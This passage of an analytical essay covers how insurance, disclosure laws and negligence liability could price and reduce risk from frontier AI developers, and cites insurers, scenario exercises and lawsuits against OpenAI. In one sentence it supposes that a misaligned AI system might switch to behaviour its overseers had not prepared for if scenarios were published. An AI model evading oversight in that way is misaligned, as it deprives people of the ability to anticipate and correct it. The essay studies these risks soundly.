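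The larger problem is that both developers may now find insurance too expensive. A would pay $26 for every dollar of expected claims. If it could afford a $1 billion judgment, it might prefer to go uninsured unless a law or contract required cover. B would still have a reason to improve without insurance, because matching A would cut its expected legal bill by $18 million, provided it could also pay the judgment. The premium would matter more to a developer that couldn't pay, but that developer has less reason to insure against damages it would never have to pay.

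Setting aside the full $1 billion is the most expensive approach, and insurers normally avoid it by pooling risks. If an insurer had 100 customers like A whose losses were independent, $2 billion of capital would be enough in all but about one year in 900. The capital would cost each customer $1 million, and the premium would be $3 million. Insurers can't pool frontier AI developers this way because there are too few of them, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. A large reinsurer could still use the same capital to back both AI and hurricane policies, since it would rarely have to pay out on both in one year. This might bring A's price well below $52 million, a reduction that A could not achieve by publishing information about its safeguards.

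Capital matters even more when the possible loss is larger. A 0.02 percent chance of a $10 billion loss has the same expected cost as A's risk, $2 million a year, but the charge for setting aside the full amount would be $500 million. For some of the losses people fear from AI, the average loss may not be finite, in which case the insurer cannot use even the expected-loss term.

### When the probability itself is uncertain

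A real insurer wouldn't know that B's yearly chance of a loss was 2 percent. The evidence might show only that it was between 1 and 5 percent. Economists call this ambiguity, to distinguish it from a gamble with known odds. B's expected loss could then be from $10 million to $50 million. An insurer that used the midpoint would charge $80 million including capital, and one that assumed the worst would charge $100 million.

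Insurers have a reason beyond timidity to assume the worst. If several insurers each guess at B's risk, B will buy from the one with the lowest guess, so the winning insurer has probably guessed too low. Each insurer therefore has reason to add a margin for this before it quotes.

Ambiguity makes disclosure worth more to B. Suppose B publishes evidence that narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. The cautious insurer lowers its price from $100 million to $75 million, although B is no safer than before. This reduction illustrates Weil's surcharge on opacity. B saves $25 million by becoming easier to assess, but would save only $18 million by becoming as safe as A if both probabilities were known. B might therefore choose the safeguard that is easiest to document over the one that works best.

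News can also widen the range. A report of an unfamiliar way around B's safeguards could move a cautious insurer from $75 million back to $100 million, even if the flaw turned out to be minor. B therefore has a reason not to publish such a report unless the law requires it to.

### Building estimates from scenarios

When there are no past claims to count, an insurer can describe a disaster in detail and estimate what it would cost. The US terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers for estimates of this kind. In its 2024 data request, the programme describes a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, time of day and wind direction. It asks each insurer for its likely losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers. An insurer can estimate these by looking up which buildings and employers it covers inside the zone.

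Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar exercise for frontier AI. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who has written on drug regulation. The process runs in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of government, writes a detailed story of a disaster involving AI.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the disaster is over a given period and how much it would cost.
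3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for disasters that have already happened somewhere.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts another round.

For disasters that do not overlap, the expected losses add up. If underwriters gave B a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack, a 0.2 percent chance of a $2.5 billion failure of infrastructure and a 0.05 percent chance of a $10 billion biological attack, the total would be $10 million plus $5 million plus $5 million, or $20 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on history and notices only a fraction π of the risks that a scenario writer would find. That analyst's error is

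bias = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

where λ is the yearly rate of the imagined disasters and ξ their average cost. If π is one quarter and the imagined disasters have an expected cost of $20 million, the analyst's estimate is $15 million too low.

Detailed scenarios also help an insurer decide which disclosures matter. In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to plan a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars. The likelihood of the attack depends partly on whether the model's safeguards stop the terrorist's requests, so a developer's published tests are directly relevant. The number of victims depends on ridership, which the developer doesn't affect.

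The proposal separates the writers from the underwriters because a vivid story can make a remote danger feel likely. Underwriters who did not write the story are freer to call it far-fetched. In the paper's model, this separation limits exaggeration, provided the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. The opposite seems at least as plausible, since the largest disasters least resemble anything underwriters have priced before.

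There is generally less reason to trust the probability estimates than the loss estimates. The terrorism exercise is mainly about what an attack would cost, not how likely it is, so it provides no record of underwriters getting the probabilities right, which is harder. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates can't be checked against reality without an actual catastrophe, but their model assumes that errors in the loss estimates average out to zero and that an analyst who ignores scenarios cannot do better on the same risks. Much of the advantage they find for scenarios follows from those assumptions. They also treat disasters as independent, though they concede that a newly discovered exploit might set off several attacks in a row. They suggest trying the method to find out whether it is useful, which is fair for a proposal, but an insurer could not yet rely on it to tell A from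 B.

An estimate built this way also grows as writers think of more disasters, and it leaves out any they fail to imagine. Two insurers could therefore charge B different premiums just because one had commissioned more stories. A shared set of scenarios would avoid this. Trout and colleagues suggest that the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office commission AI scenarios through the terrorism programme, so that all insurers would answer the same questions. Carpenter and colleagues would keep some scenarios private, because malicious people might learn from them and a misaligned AI system might switch to behaviour its overseers had not prepared for.

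### Private questions and public disclosure

A developer's own insurer doesn't need much public information. It can send B a questionnaire, hire people to test the model and cancel the policy if B's answers turn out to be false. Losing $1 billion of cover is a much heavier penalty than the $1 million maximum under SB 53. B can also tell its insurer in confidence things that would help attackers if published. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers charge less to customers who give testers deeper access, which requires no disclosure law.

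The main reply is that most policies exposed to AI risk cover businesses that use models, and their insurers have no contract with the developer. According to Trout and colleagues, as of March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from silent cover, meaning older policies that neither named nor excluded AI losses. A hospital's insurer can cancel the hospital's policy for lying about its own precautions. But the hospital may know nothing about developer B's safeguards, and B has no obligation to answer the insurer's questions.

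Suppose an insurer covers 400 businesses that run on B's model, and each has a 2 percent yearly chance of losing $2.5 million because the model fails. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If the failures were independent, the insurer would pay about eight claims in a typical year and almost never more than 20, so $50 million would be enough in nearly every year. If the failures all came from one defect in B's model, the insurer would pay $1 billion in one year out of 50 and nothing in the rest. Holding enough capital to cover that year would cost about 20 times as much, even though the expected loss is the same.

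Insurers regard this as a serious obstacle. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few underlying models was the clearest new problem among them. It quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that caused "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments.

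Leung and colleagues set six conditions for a risk to be insurable. Public disclosure mainly helps with one of them, the ability to assess probability and severity, because it can show the hospital's insurer that a defect is more likely in B's model than in A's. Another condition is that claims are independent, and disclosure can't make the 400 claims independent. To meet that condition, the insurer would have to limit how many of its customers relied on B or exclude losses that began with the model's developer. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now.

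They also propose that developers supply the missing information privately, by giving insurers data about each customer's use of a model, such as which version the customer runs, whether it has switched off the content filters, and how often the developer blocks its requests. An insurer would learn a good deal about the hospital from this, but B would still choose what to reveal about itself.

Reinsurers are a step further from B, because their contracts are with insurers. One reinsurer may cover a dozen insurers whose customers all depend on B, and none of the dozen can see the whole exposure. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums on to reinsurers, so reinsurers' views of AI developers could have a large effect on what insurers and their customers pay. A reinsurer can read what B publishes directly, but what B tells a customer privately reaches the reinsurer only if the customer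 and then the insurer pass it on.

A common source also lets insurers compare companies. If B tells its insurer that 1 attack in 50 gets past its safeguards, the insurer can't judge whether that is bad unless it also has A's figure from the same test. Insurers rarely volunteer such figures to each other. The large cyber insurers set up a joint data company only in 2021, after ransomware had driven up their losses.

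Fire insurance solves both problems. The Insurance Services Office, a private rating body, scores American communities' fire protection on a scale of up to 105.5 points, and property insurers use the scores to price cover for buildings. A homeowner's insurer doesn't have or need a contract with the local fire department. The hospital's insurer is in a closely similar position, which supports the case for common ratings of AI developers. But insurers can get ratings by subscription, without anyone else seeing them. Sharing the information in confidence among all insurers and reinsurers would serve pricing nearly as well as publishing it. The stronger reasons for full publication concern investors, customers and victims.

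### When the news comes before the policy

An older objection is that information can arrive too early. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community in which everyone owns the same claims to next year's corn and holds the same beliefs about two possible futures. Each person will have 200 units in one future and 80 in the other. If an outsider tells everybody which future is coming, prices change, but nobody can gain by trading because they all own the same claims. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for the forecast.

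Economists now use the term "Hirshleifer effect" for a stronger result, in which early news makes insurance impossible. Suppose exactly one of ten developers has a hidden flaw that will cause a $100 million loss, and nobody knows which. Ignoring capital, each can insure for $10 million. If a published test identifies the flawed developer before anyone has bought a policy, the other nine need no cover, and no insurer will sell it to the tenth for less than $100 million. The total loss is the same, but developers can no longer exchange a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million for a certain cost of $10 million.

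Hirshleifer gave the best reply to his own result when he pointed out that it holds only if people can do nothing with the news except trade. He extended his example so that each person could give up one unit of corn for either 25 more units in the good future or 24 more in the bad one. Corn is scarcer in the bad future, so a claim to one unit there sells for 0.5, compared with 0.3 in the good future. The 24 units are worth 12 and the 25 units 7.5, so everyone prepares for the bad future. If a public forecast then reveals that the good future is coming, everyone switches to the investment that will produce corn. Similarly, if the flawed developer can repair its model for $30 million, the published test reduces the total cost from $100 million to $30 million.

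In the same example, public information is better than private information. If only one person knows that the good future is coming, he still makes the useless investment, because he can sell the 24 units at the old price before anyone else finds out. An investor who privately learned of B's flaw could likewise sell its shares at a profit while the model stayed as it was. Insurance is somewhat different because an insurer that learns of the flaw can raise B's premium, though B may then look for an insurer that knows less.

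The objection also assumes that everyone is equally ignorant. If the flawed developer already knows about its flaw, secrecy doesn't preserve the pool of ten, because the developers that know they are sound have reason to leave. Disclosure laws mostly make public what developers already know, so they are more likely to prevent adverse selection than to destroy insurance. They may still discourage developers from learning more. A developer that must publish a bad result, and expects its premium to rise sharply afterward, has a reason to renew its policy before running the test or to skip the test.

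Selling cover before the test would avoid most of the harm. If all ten developers were already insured, the insurer would pay $30 million for the repair to avoid a $100 million claim, and the fair premium would fall to $3 million each. The policies would have to last long enough for a developer to test its model and fix it before the insurer could change the price. But few insurers would fix B's premium for five years when its models change every few months.

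## What cover AI developers can buy and whether insurers make them safer

Insurance gives an AI developer a reason to become safer only if the developer buys a policy and the insurer bases the price, or the decision to offer cover, on what the developer does. In October 2026, neither condition held for most of the risk from frontier models. Developers could buy cover for only a small part of what they might owe, and most of the AI risk that insurers carried came from policies sold to other businesses, whose prices didn't account for AI.

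### Exclusions and silent cover

Many American insurers write business policies on standard forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office. Since 1 January 2026, those forms have included optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS cites a press report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI.

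The retreat is smaller than these figures make it look. The total is about 48 filings per state, roughly what a few dozen insurers would produce by filing in almost every state. A filing also only gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion. AIG, one of the insurers that filed, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and advises businesses to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data breaches or professional services, which an insurer could also apply to an AI claim. But some of the new wording is very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which might let it refuse to pay based on a plaintiff's allegation alone.

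Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wants insurers not to adopt the AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. The letter is partly a negotiating move, since Marsh bargains on behalf of buyers, but it could work because insurers that adopt the exclusions risk losing Marsh's clients.

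Even if Marsh wins, safer developers gain little. Most AI cover would stay silent, and Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, said in February that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. A hospital with silent cover pays the same premium whether it uses A's model or B's. If its insurer excludes AI, the hospital pays nothing for AI cover and bears the losses itself, so choosing the safer model doesn't lower its premium then either.

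### What the specialists sell

A few sellers offer policies that name AI. Munich Re, a reinsurer that has backed guarantees of AI performance since 2018, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. AIUC offers the same limit. Armilla, a start-up, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and Testudo, a British start-up, began selling cover that month. All of them have a commercial interest in persuading businesses that ordinary policies don't fully cover AI risks.

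Leung and colleagues give the most detailed picture of this market. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items. The threats came from lists that security specialists maintain, and include invented facts, deepfake fraud and rogue agents. The insurance items were 14 products that advertise AI cover, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents, then settled disagreements by discussion.

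| Public position on the threat | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised as covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| None found, or not applicable | 969 | n/a |

The first row is an upper bound, because the study counted a product as covering a threat if its advertising named the threat. By this measure, AIUC had the broadest cover, with 44 of the 55 threats, and Munich Re's guarantee covered 12. The gap may reflect marketing more than which claims each would pay, since the researchers didn't examine the contracts. The threats they chose also make the study a better guide to insurance for businesses that use AI than for the companies that train it.

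In a companion paper, the same group compared the threats with 3,054 publicly recorded AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change from those in a model's training data, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent kind of recent incident. Insurers seem to have started with the risks they could define and limit in a contract, not necessarily those that do the most harm.

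Specialist insurers inspect the systems they cover. Hindustan Times reports that they often set terms by running simulations to see how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. A vendor that needs cover to win customers has good reason to pass such a test. It is still unknown whether the tests reduce losses. In mid-2026, AIUC and Armilla had less than two years of experience with these policies, and none of the sellers of explicit AI cover in the study had published the claims data needed to measure the effect.

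### What a frontier developer can buy

OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and is paying it from its own funds, according to CSIS. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Journal that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

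Lewin-Smith sells the scarce cover, but Anthropic, one of the largest potential buyers, agrees with him that it is scarce. In the prospectus for its share sale, quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and that its existing policies may not be enough for claims over misuse by outsiders or its models' own behaviour. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the passage isn't an estimate of how likely such an incident is. It is more persuasive as evidence about the insurance market, because a company with ample cover would want investors to know.

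Trout found that the largest single insurance policies in other industries, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, and he estimates that any one company can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover. Insurers he spoke to thought an AI developer might get a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, whereas cyber policies typically cost 0.05 to 0.5 percent. He expects that insurers would refuse to cover more than about $500 million. The policies that developers already hold almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and harm from nuclear or radiological material, which include some of the worst cases in the state disclosure laws.

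Low coverage limits weaken the incentive to become safer even when the insurer prices the risk perfectly. Suppose again that the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is 2 percent at B and 0.2 percent at A. An insurer that covers only the first $50 million expects to pay $1 million a year for B and $100,000 for A. By becoming as safe as A, B would prevent $18 million of expected harm a year but save only $900,000 on its premium. With a limit of $300 million, it would save $5.4 million. The rest of its incentive would have to come from damages B expected to pay out of its own funds.

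A developer can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that sells insurance to its own parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for other technology risks. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance. But it answers to the company whose safeguards it would have to criticise, and any excess premium it charges stays within the group.

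Developers also use contracts to leave losses with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to that customer's fees over the previous 12 months, and its competitors have similar terms, with an exception for copyright and other intellectual-property claims. If a hospital paid B $200,000 in fees and lost $2.5 million because B's model failed, it could recover at most $200,000 from B. The hospital's insurer would pay the other $2.3 million if the policy covered it. Even if that insurer knew exactly how dangerous B's model was, it would charge the higher premium to the hospital. B would lose money only if customers then left or demanded a lower price. These terms don't bind strangers whom the model harms, but they would have to sue for compensation.

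### One model and many claims

The limits are low partly because one defect in B's model could bring claims from many customers at once. Covering customers in different countries and industries protects an insurer against storms, but not against a defect in a model that a Florida hospital and a Norwegian law firm both use.

One AI provider's failure can produce claims from many of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers already cover hurricanes, which do the same. Leung and colleagues point out that a hurricane, however, comes from outside the insured businesses and has a measurable strength, so a contract can specify the wind speed at which a reinsurer starts to pay. Nobody has an agreed scale for how badly a model has failed, and an hour's outage may cost customers less than a subtle error that goes unnoticed for a month. None of the 26 products and exclusions they examined covers this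 accumulation of losses. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to cap total claims from one provider's failure, or exclude them, before anyone designs a way to share the loss.

Such a cap would do little to improve safety. It would limit how many of an insurer's customers could depend on one model, and if A and B were equally popular, it would restrict both equally, regardless of which was safer. The insurer would respond to market share, which is easier to observe than the chance of a defect.

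The danger may also be smaller than insurers fear. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. According to early reports cited by Trout, premiums did not rise much afterwards. However, most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, so the episode shows only that insurers had kept their exposure manageable. They might not have been able to cover the whole loss.

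### When insurers reduce harm

Supporters of "regulation by insurance" argue that insurers protect their own money by using pricing, inspections and conditions of cover to make customers safer. They can cite fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, who encouraged building in brick, and American car insurers, who paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags. Sceptics reply that insured customers may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard, and that insurers have sometimes helped customers avoid lawsuits rather than accidents.

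To work out when each side is right, Trout compares the care a firm takes with insurance to the care it would take without it. Suppose B ought to spend $10 million a year on safeguards but, under pressure from competitors, spends only $6 million. Once insured, it would be tempted to cut this to $4 million. If the insurer's discounts and inspections raise spending to $8 million, insurance has reduced harm on balance, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If they raise it only to $5 million, the public is worse off than if B had no insurance, despite the insurer's efforts.

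Insurance can therefore improve safety most where firms were already careless. Trout expects such carelessness mainly around rare, large accidents that hurt people other than the customer, since customers can punish a firm for selling them a dangerous product. Evidence from pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies he reviews, cover for small, frequent pollution had little benefit or made things worse, while cover for catastrophes such as oil spills reduced harm.

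He argues that frontier developers have many reasons to take too little care. They are racing for a market that may reward whoever gets there first. Each would pay the full cost of its safety research while competitors shared the benefits, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all. The company most willing to race ahead probably also underestimates the danger most. Insurers face different pressures. European rules, for instance, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which forces it to study rare disasters.

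Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay was a smaller part of the problem. Using figures from mid-2025, he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability, while many start-ups could not and OpenAI's position was unclear. He doubts that OpenAI's chief executive would behave much differently if the company had to keep $20 billion in cash. This doubt rests on intuition, but it also counts against his own proposal, because if a $20 billion reserve wouldn't change a developer's behaviour, a premium in the tens of millions might not either. Insurers would probably have to influence developers through inspections and the threat to withdraw cover.

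Insurers work harder when they have more at stake. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones. For small policies in a new market, insurers tend to set a rough price and wait to learn more from claims. Specialised insurers do better. For example, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on what the engineers find.

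Whether insurers make AI developers safer also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts often compare a firm's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry then has a reason to bring the worst firms up to normal practice, but little reason to fund research that would improve it, because a higher standard would make more of its customers liable. Strict liability removes this problem, since the insurer pays for the harm whatever the normal practice is.

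Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer but will not do it unprompted. He warns that a law would achieve little if it required many firms to buy broad cover with limits around $100 million and let insurers exclude catastrophes. He recommends that governments require only the few leading developers to buy cover, of at least about $2 billion, against named catastrophes, and bar captives (insurers owned by the company they insure) from providing it. He expects this to lead to a single dedicated insurer, perhaps owned jointly by the developers.

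Today's market is closer to the version he warns against. The specialists sell a wide range of voluntary cover to many businesses. Their limits of $25 million to $50 million are well below the level at which insurers pay close attention. Sceptics and supporters of regulation by insurance could therefore agree that insurers currently do little to restrain frontier developers.

### The cyber-insurance record

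Schwarcz and Wolff think this would still be true even if the law made developers liable for more. Their evidence comes from more than two decades of cyber insurance, which is the closest precedent because it also covers fast-changing software that many businesses share.

Cyber insurers usually assessed new customers with a long questionnaire. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, without revealing that it had set the system up badly or left some accounts out. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Spending more on security often didn't lower a company's premium, so the company had little financial reason to do it. Insurers could have inspected customers more thoroughly, but an insurer that insisted on this risked losing the customer to a competitor with a shorter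 form.

Insurers also had trouble learning which precautions worked, partly because the lawyers who withheld findings from hacked companies sometimes kept details of the safeguards out of insurers' claims files too. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same trouble. There is even less agreement about what makes an AI model safe than about what makes a network secure, and few insurers employ people who could judge. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will reduce their customers' legal exposure, perhaps with token safeguards, but do little to reduce the danger.

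Trout cites a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, who found that new data tools were changing how cyber insurers advertised and set prices, but had a small and "largely symbolic" effect on what insurers did. Talesh had earlier found that insurers covering employment claims mostly coached employers to avoid being sued, and did much less to make workplaces fairer.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and get information from the cloud companies that host them. They have also settled on some requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers. An insurer could test an AI model in a similar way, and more cheaply than it could test a nuclear reactor. He adds that disclosure laws helped, because insurers and their customers turned to preventing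 breaches once it became harder to hide them. This supports the claim that disclosure makes insurance work better, though it also means insurers needed the law's help to improve.

His second argument is that crude prices still do some good. Premiums based on revenue rise as a company grows, which discourages it from expanding a dangerous activity too fast. Suppose an insurer can't tell A from B and charges each the average premium of $11 million. If each developer doubles its business, and its premium and expected losses double too, A's growth adds $2 million of expected losses and B's adds $20 million, yet each pays $11 million more. The industry as a whole grows more cautiously, but A pays too much to expand, B pays too little, and neither saves anything by improving its safeguards. Crude pricing therefore gives little support to the claim that disclosure lets markets reward the safer developer,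 because markets can do that only if they can tell the two apart.

Trout also points to cyber insurers' profits. In 2017 two attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, but the industry still paid out only 32.4 percent of its premiums in claims. By Trout's own yardstick, insurers that pay out less than 40 percent are probably charging too much, so that year is better evidence that insurers were cautious than that they priced risk accurately. He blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which almost nobody had foreseen. But the pandemic can't explain all of the jump in ransomware claims, which Schwarcz and Wolff say began in 2019. Insurers recovered by raising prices, and Trout accepts that industry-wide profits are weak evidence of whether each customer paid the right premium.

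The main disagreement is whether insuring frontier developers would be more like insuring computer networks or nuclear plants. Cyber insurers have thousands of customers, most of them too small to justify a visit from an engineer. There are few frontier developers, and one insurer with billions of dollars at stake could afford to station staff at each. Trout notes that Schwarcz himself, in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, accepted that specialised insurers can reduce losses. But AI models change faster than reactors, and a developer may replace one before an inspector has finished examining it. Nuclear operators also answer to a powerful federal regulator, so their safety record doesn't show how much insurers would have achieved on their own.

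Directors' and officers' insurance pays when someone sues a company's leaders personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested using it to strengthen the voluntary agreement on internal controls that leading AI companies signed in September. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors, according to Hindustan Times. However, a 2006 study by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, which Trout cites, found that these insurers often failed to take steps that could have limited corporate wrongdoing. Sacks's proposal could also reduce disclosure, because directors who could lose their cover over a written warning would have a reason to discourage staff from writing one.

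## How courts use what developers disclose

The price that courts put on a developer's risk is the damages it expects to pay:

expected liability = chance of harm × chance that a court holds the developer liable × damages

Developer B still has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss. It would expect to pay $20 million a year if its victims always sued and won, but $8 million if they won 40 percent of the time. Under negligence, B can avoid this liability by buying whatever safeguard reasonable care requires. If that safeguard costs $10 million a year, B would spend less by going without it and paying the expected $8 million in damages. If victims won 60 percent of the time, expected damages would be $12 million, and buying the safeguard would be cheaper.

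Disclosure mostly affects the middle term, because it gives victims evidence. It can also reduce that term for A if A can prove it was careful. The sum assumes B could pay a $1 billion judgment, and it fails for losses larger than B's assets.

Weil and Arnold consider it a strength of liability that courts decide after the harm, when they know more than anyone did beforehand. But B has to choose its safeguards before the harm, so liability influences B only through its guess about what a court would later do.

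### Duty, breach and damage

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

A defendant's duty depends largely on whether it could have foreseen the harm. A developer that has published an assessment of how criminals might misuse its model can hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. The assessment is weaker evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm by a particular person. OpenAI relies on this difference in the suits over an April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The suspect allegedly used ChatGPT before the shooting, but OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026).

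A plaintiff has a stronger case if she warned the company herself. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her. In excerpts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, her lawyers cite both OpenAI's published usage policies, which prohibited what he was doing, and her report to the company, which named him. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which makes people liable for giving something dangerous to a person they should know will misuse it.

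A developer that publicly promises to monitor for a danger may owe a wider legal duty than one that promises nothing. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it carefully.

Courts judge whether a developer breached its duty of care partly by what other firms do. If most frontier developers publish frameworks that include a certain safeguard, a plaintiff can argue that a developer without it should have had it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight for this reason. A careful developer can also point to its compliance with best practice, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues cite, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for having no working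 radio receiver, although few tugboats had one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

Disclosure helps least with proving damage, because victims usually know what they have lost. But some victims don't know that an AI model was involved, or that anything happened at all. An organisation whose systems a model has entered undetected, for example, can't sue until someone tells it. Near misses give nobody a claim for compensation, although some reformers would let courts punish developers for them by increasing the damages awarded for smaller harms.

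### The Hand formula

Learned Hand, the judge who decided the tugboat case, turned its reasoning into algebra in 1947. In the form that economists now use, a defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

cost of precaution < reduction in the chance of loss × size of loss

Suppose B's $10 million safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. It would prevent $18 million of expected harm a year, more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent. Few such numbers are public.

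| Quantity | Example | What public disclosures offer a court |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $10 million a year | No figure, though a rival's framework may show that the safeguard is practical |
| Yearly chance of loss without it | 2% | No figure, though an assessment may show that the developer took the danger seriously |
| Share of that chance it removes | 90% | A rough estimate, if the developer published the same tests with and without it |
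| Size of the loss | $1 billion | A rough scale, from the disasters that the assessment describes |

The second row is the hardest to fill because no published test can distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent one, and the verdict can depend on that difference. If the safeguard removes 90 percent of the risk, it is worth $10 million only if the original chance was above about 1.1 percent. B was therefore negligent if the chance was 2 percent, but not if it was 1 percent, because the safeguard would then have prevented only $9 million of expected harm.

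Courts can judge negligence much more reliably when the precaution is cheap. If the safeguard cost $100,000, B would be negligent unless the original chance was below about 1 in 9,000, and a jury could find this without a precise estimate. Doe's case also involves a cheap precaution, since her complaint alleges that OpenAI reactivated the man's account, when keeping it closed would have cost almost nothing. Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer quoted by Daily Journal, found the decision to reactivate it more striking than anything the model did, because a human being made it "with full information".

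Disclosures made before an accident also help counter hindsight bias. Jurors who know a disaster happened tend to think it was likely. A dated assessment shows what the developer believed at the time, which may help its defense if it had honestly and carefully judged the risk to be small.

### What discovery adds and when it comes

Much of the information missing from the table is in the developer's files. In discovery, the pretrial stage of an American lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Doe's lawyers could ask for internal test results, messages between safety staff and executives, and the cost of safeguards that the company rejected. They may also be able to get confidential incident reports. California exempts these from its public records law, but that doesn't obviously stop a plaintiff from asking the developer for its own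 copy. Discovery still can't produce a yearly probability of disaster if nobody at the company estimated one.

A court can act quickly in an emergency. Within a week of Doe's suit, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Ordinary discovery is slower. In November 2025, lawyers asked for one judge to handle a group of California suits that blame ChatGPT for suicides and mental breakdowns. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. Under the San Francisco Superior Court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a stay delayed both discovery motions and challenges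 to the complaints.

Public information first matters when a lawyer decides whether to take the case. Suppose a $10 million claim would cost $500,000 to bring, and the lawyer would receive a third of any award. At a 10 percent chance of winning, the lawyer's expected share is about $333,000, less than the case would cost, so the victim probably can't find a lawyer. If a published test result raises the chance to 30 percent, the expected share rises to $1 million and the case goes ahead. The complaint must also contain enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, which judges often decide before much discovery.

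Users and their families need public disclosure less than third parties do, because they often have the chat logs. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old, quotes directly from months of his chats. A hospital that loses its records to criminals who used an AI model has no such logs, and may not know which model to ask about.

### Causation with people in between

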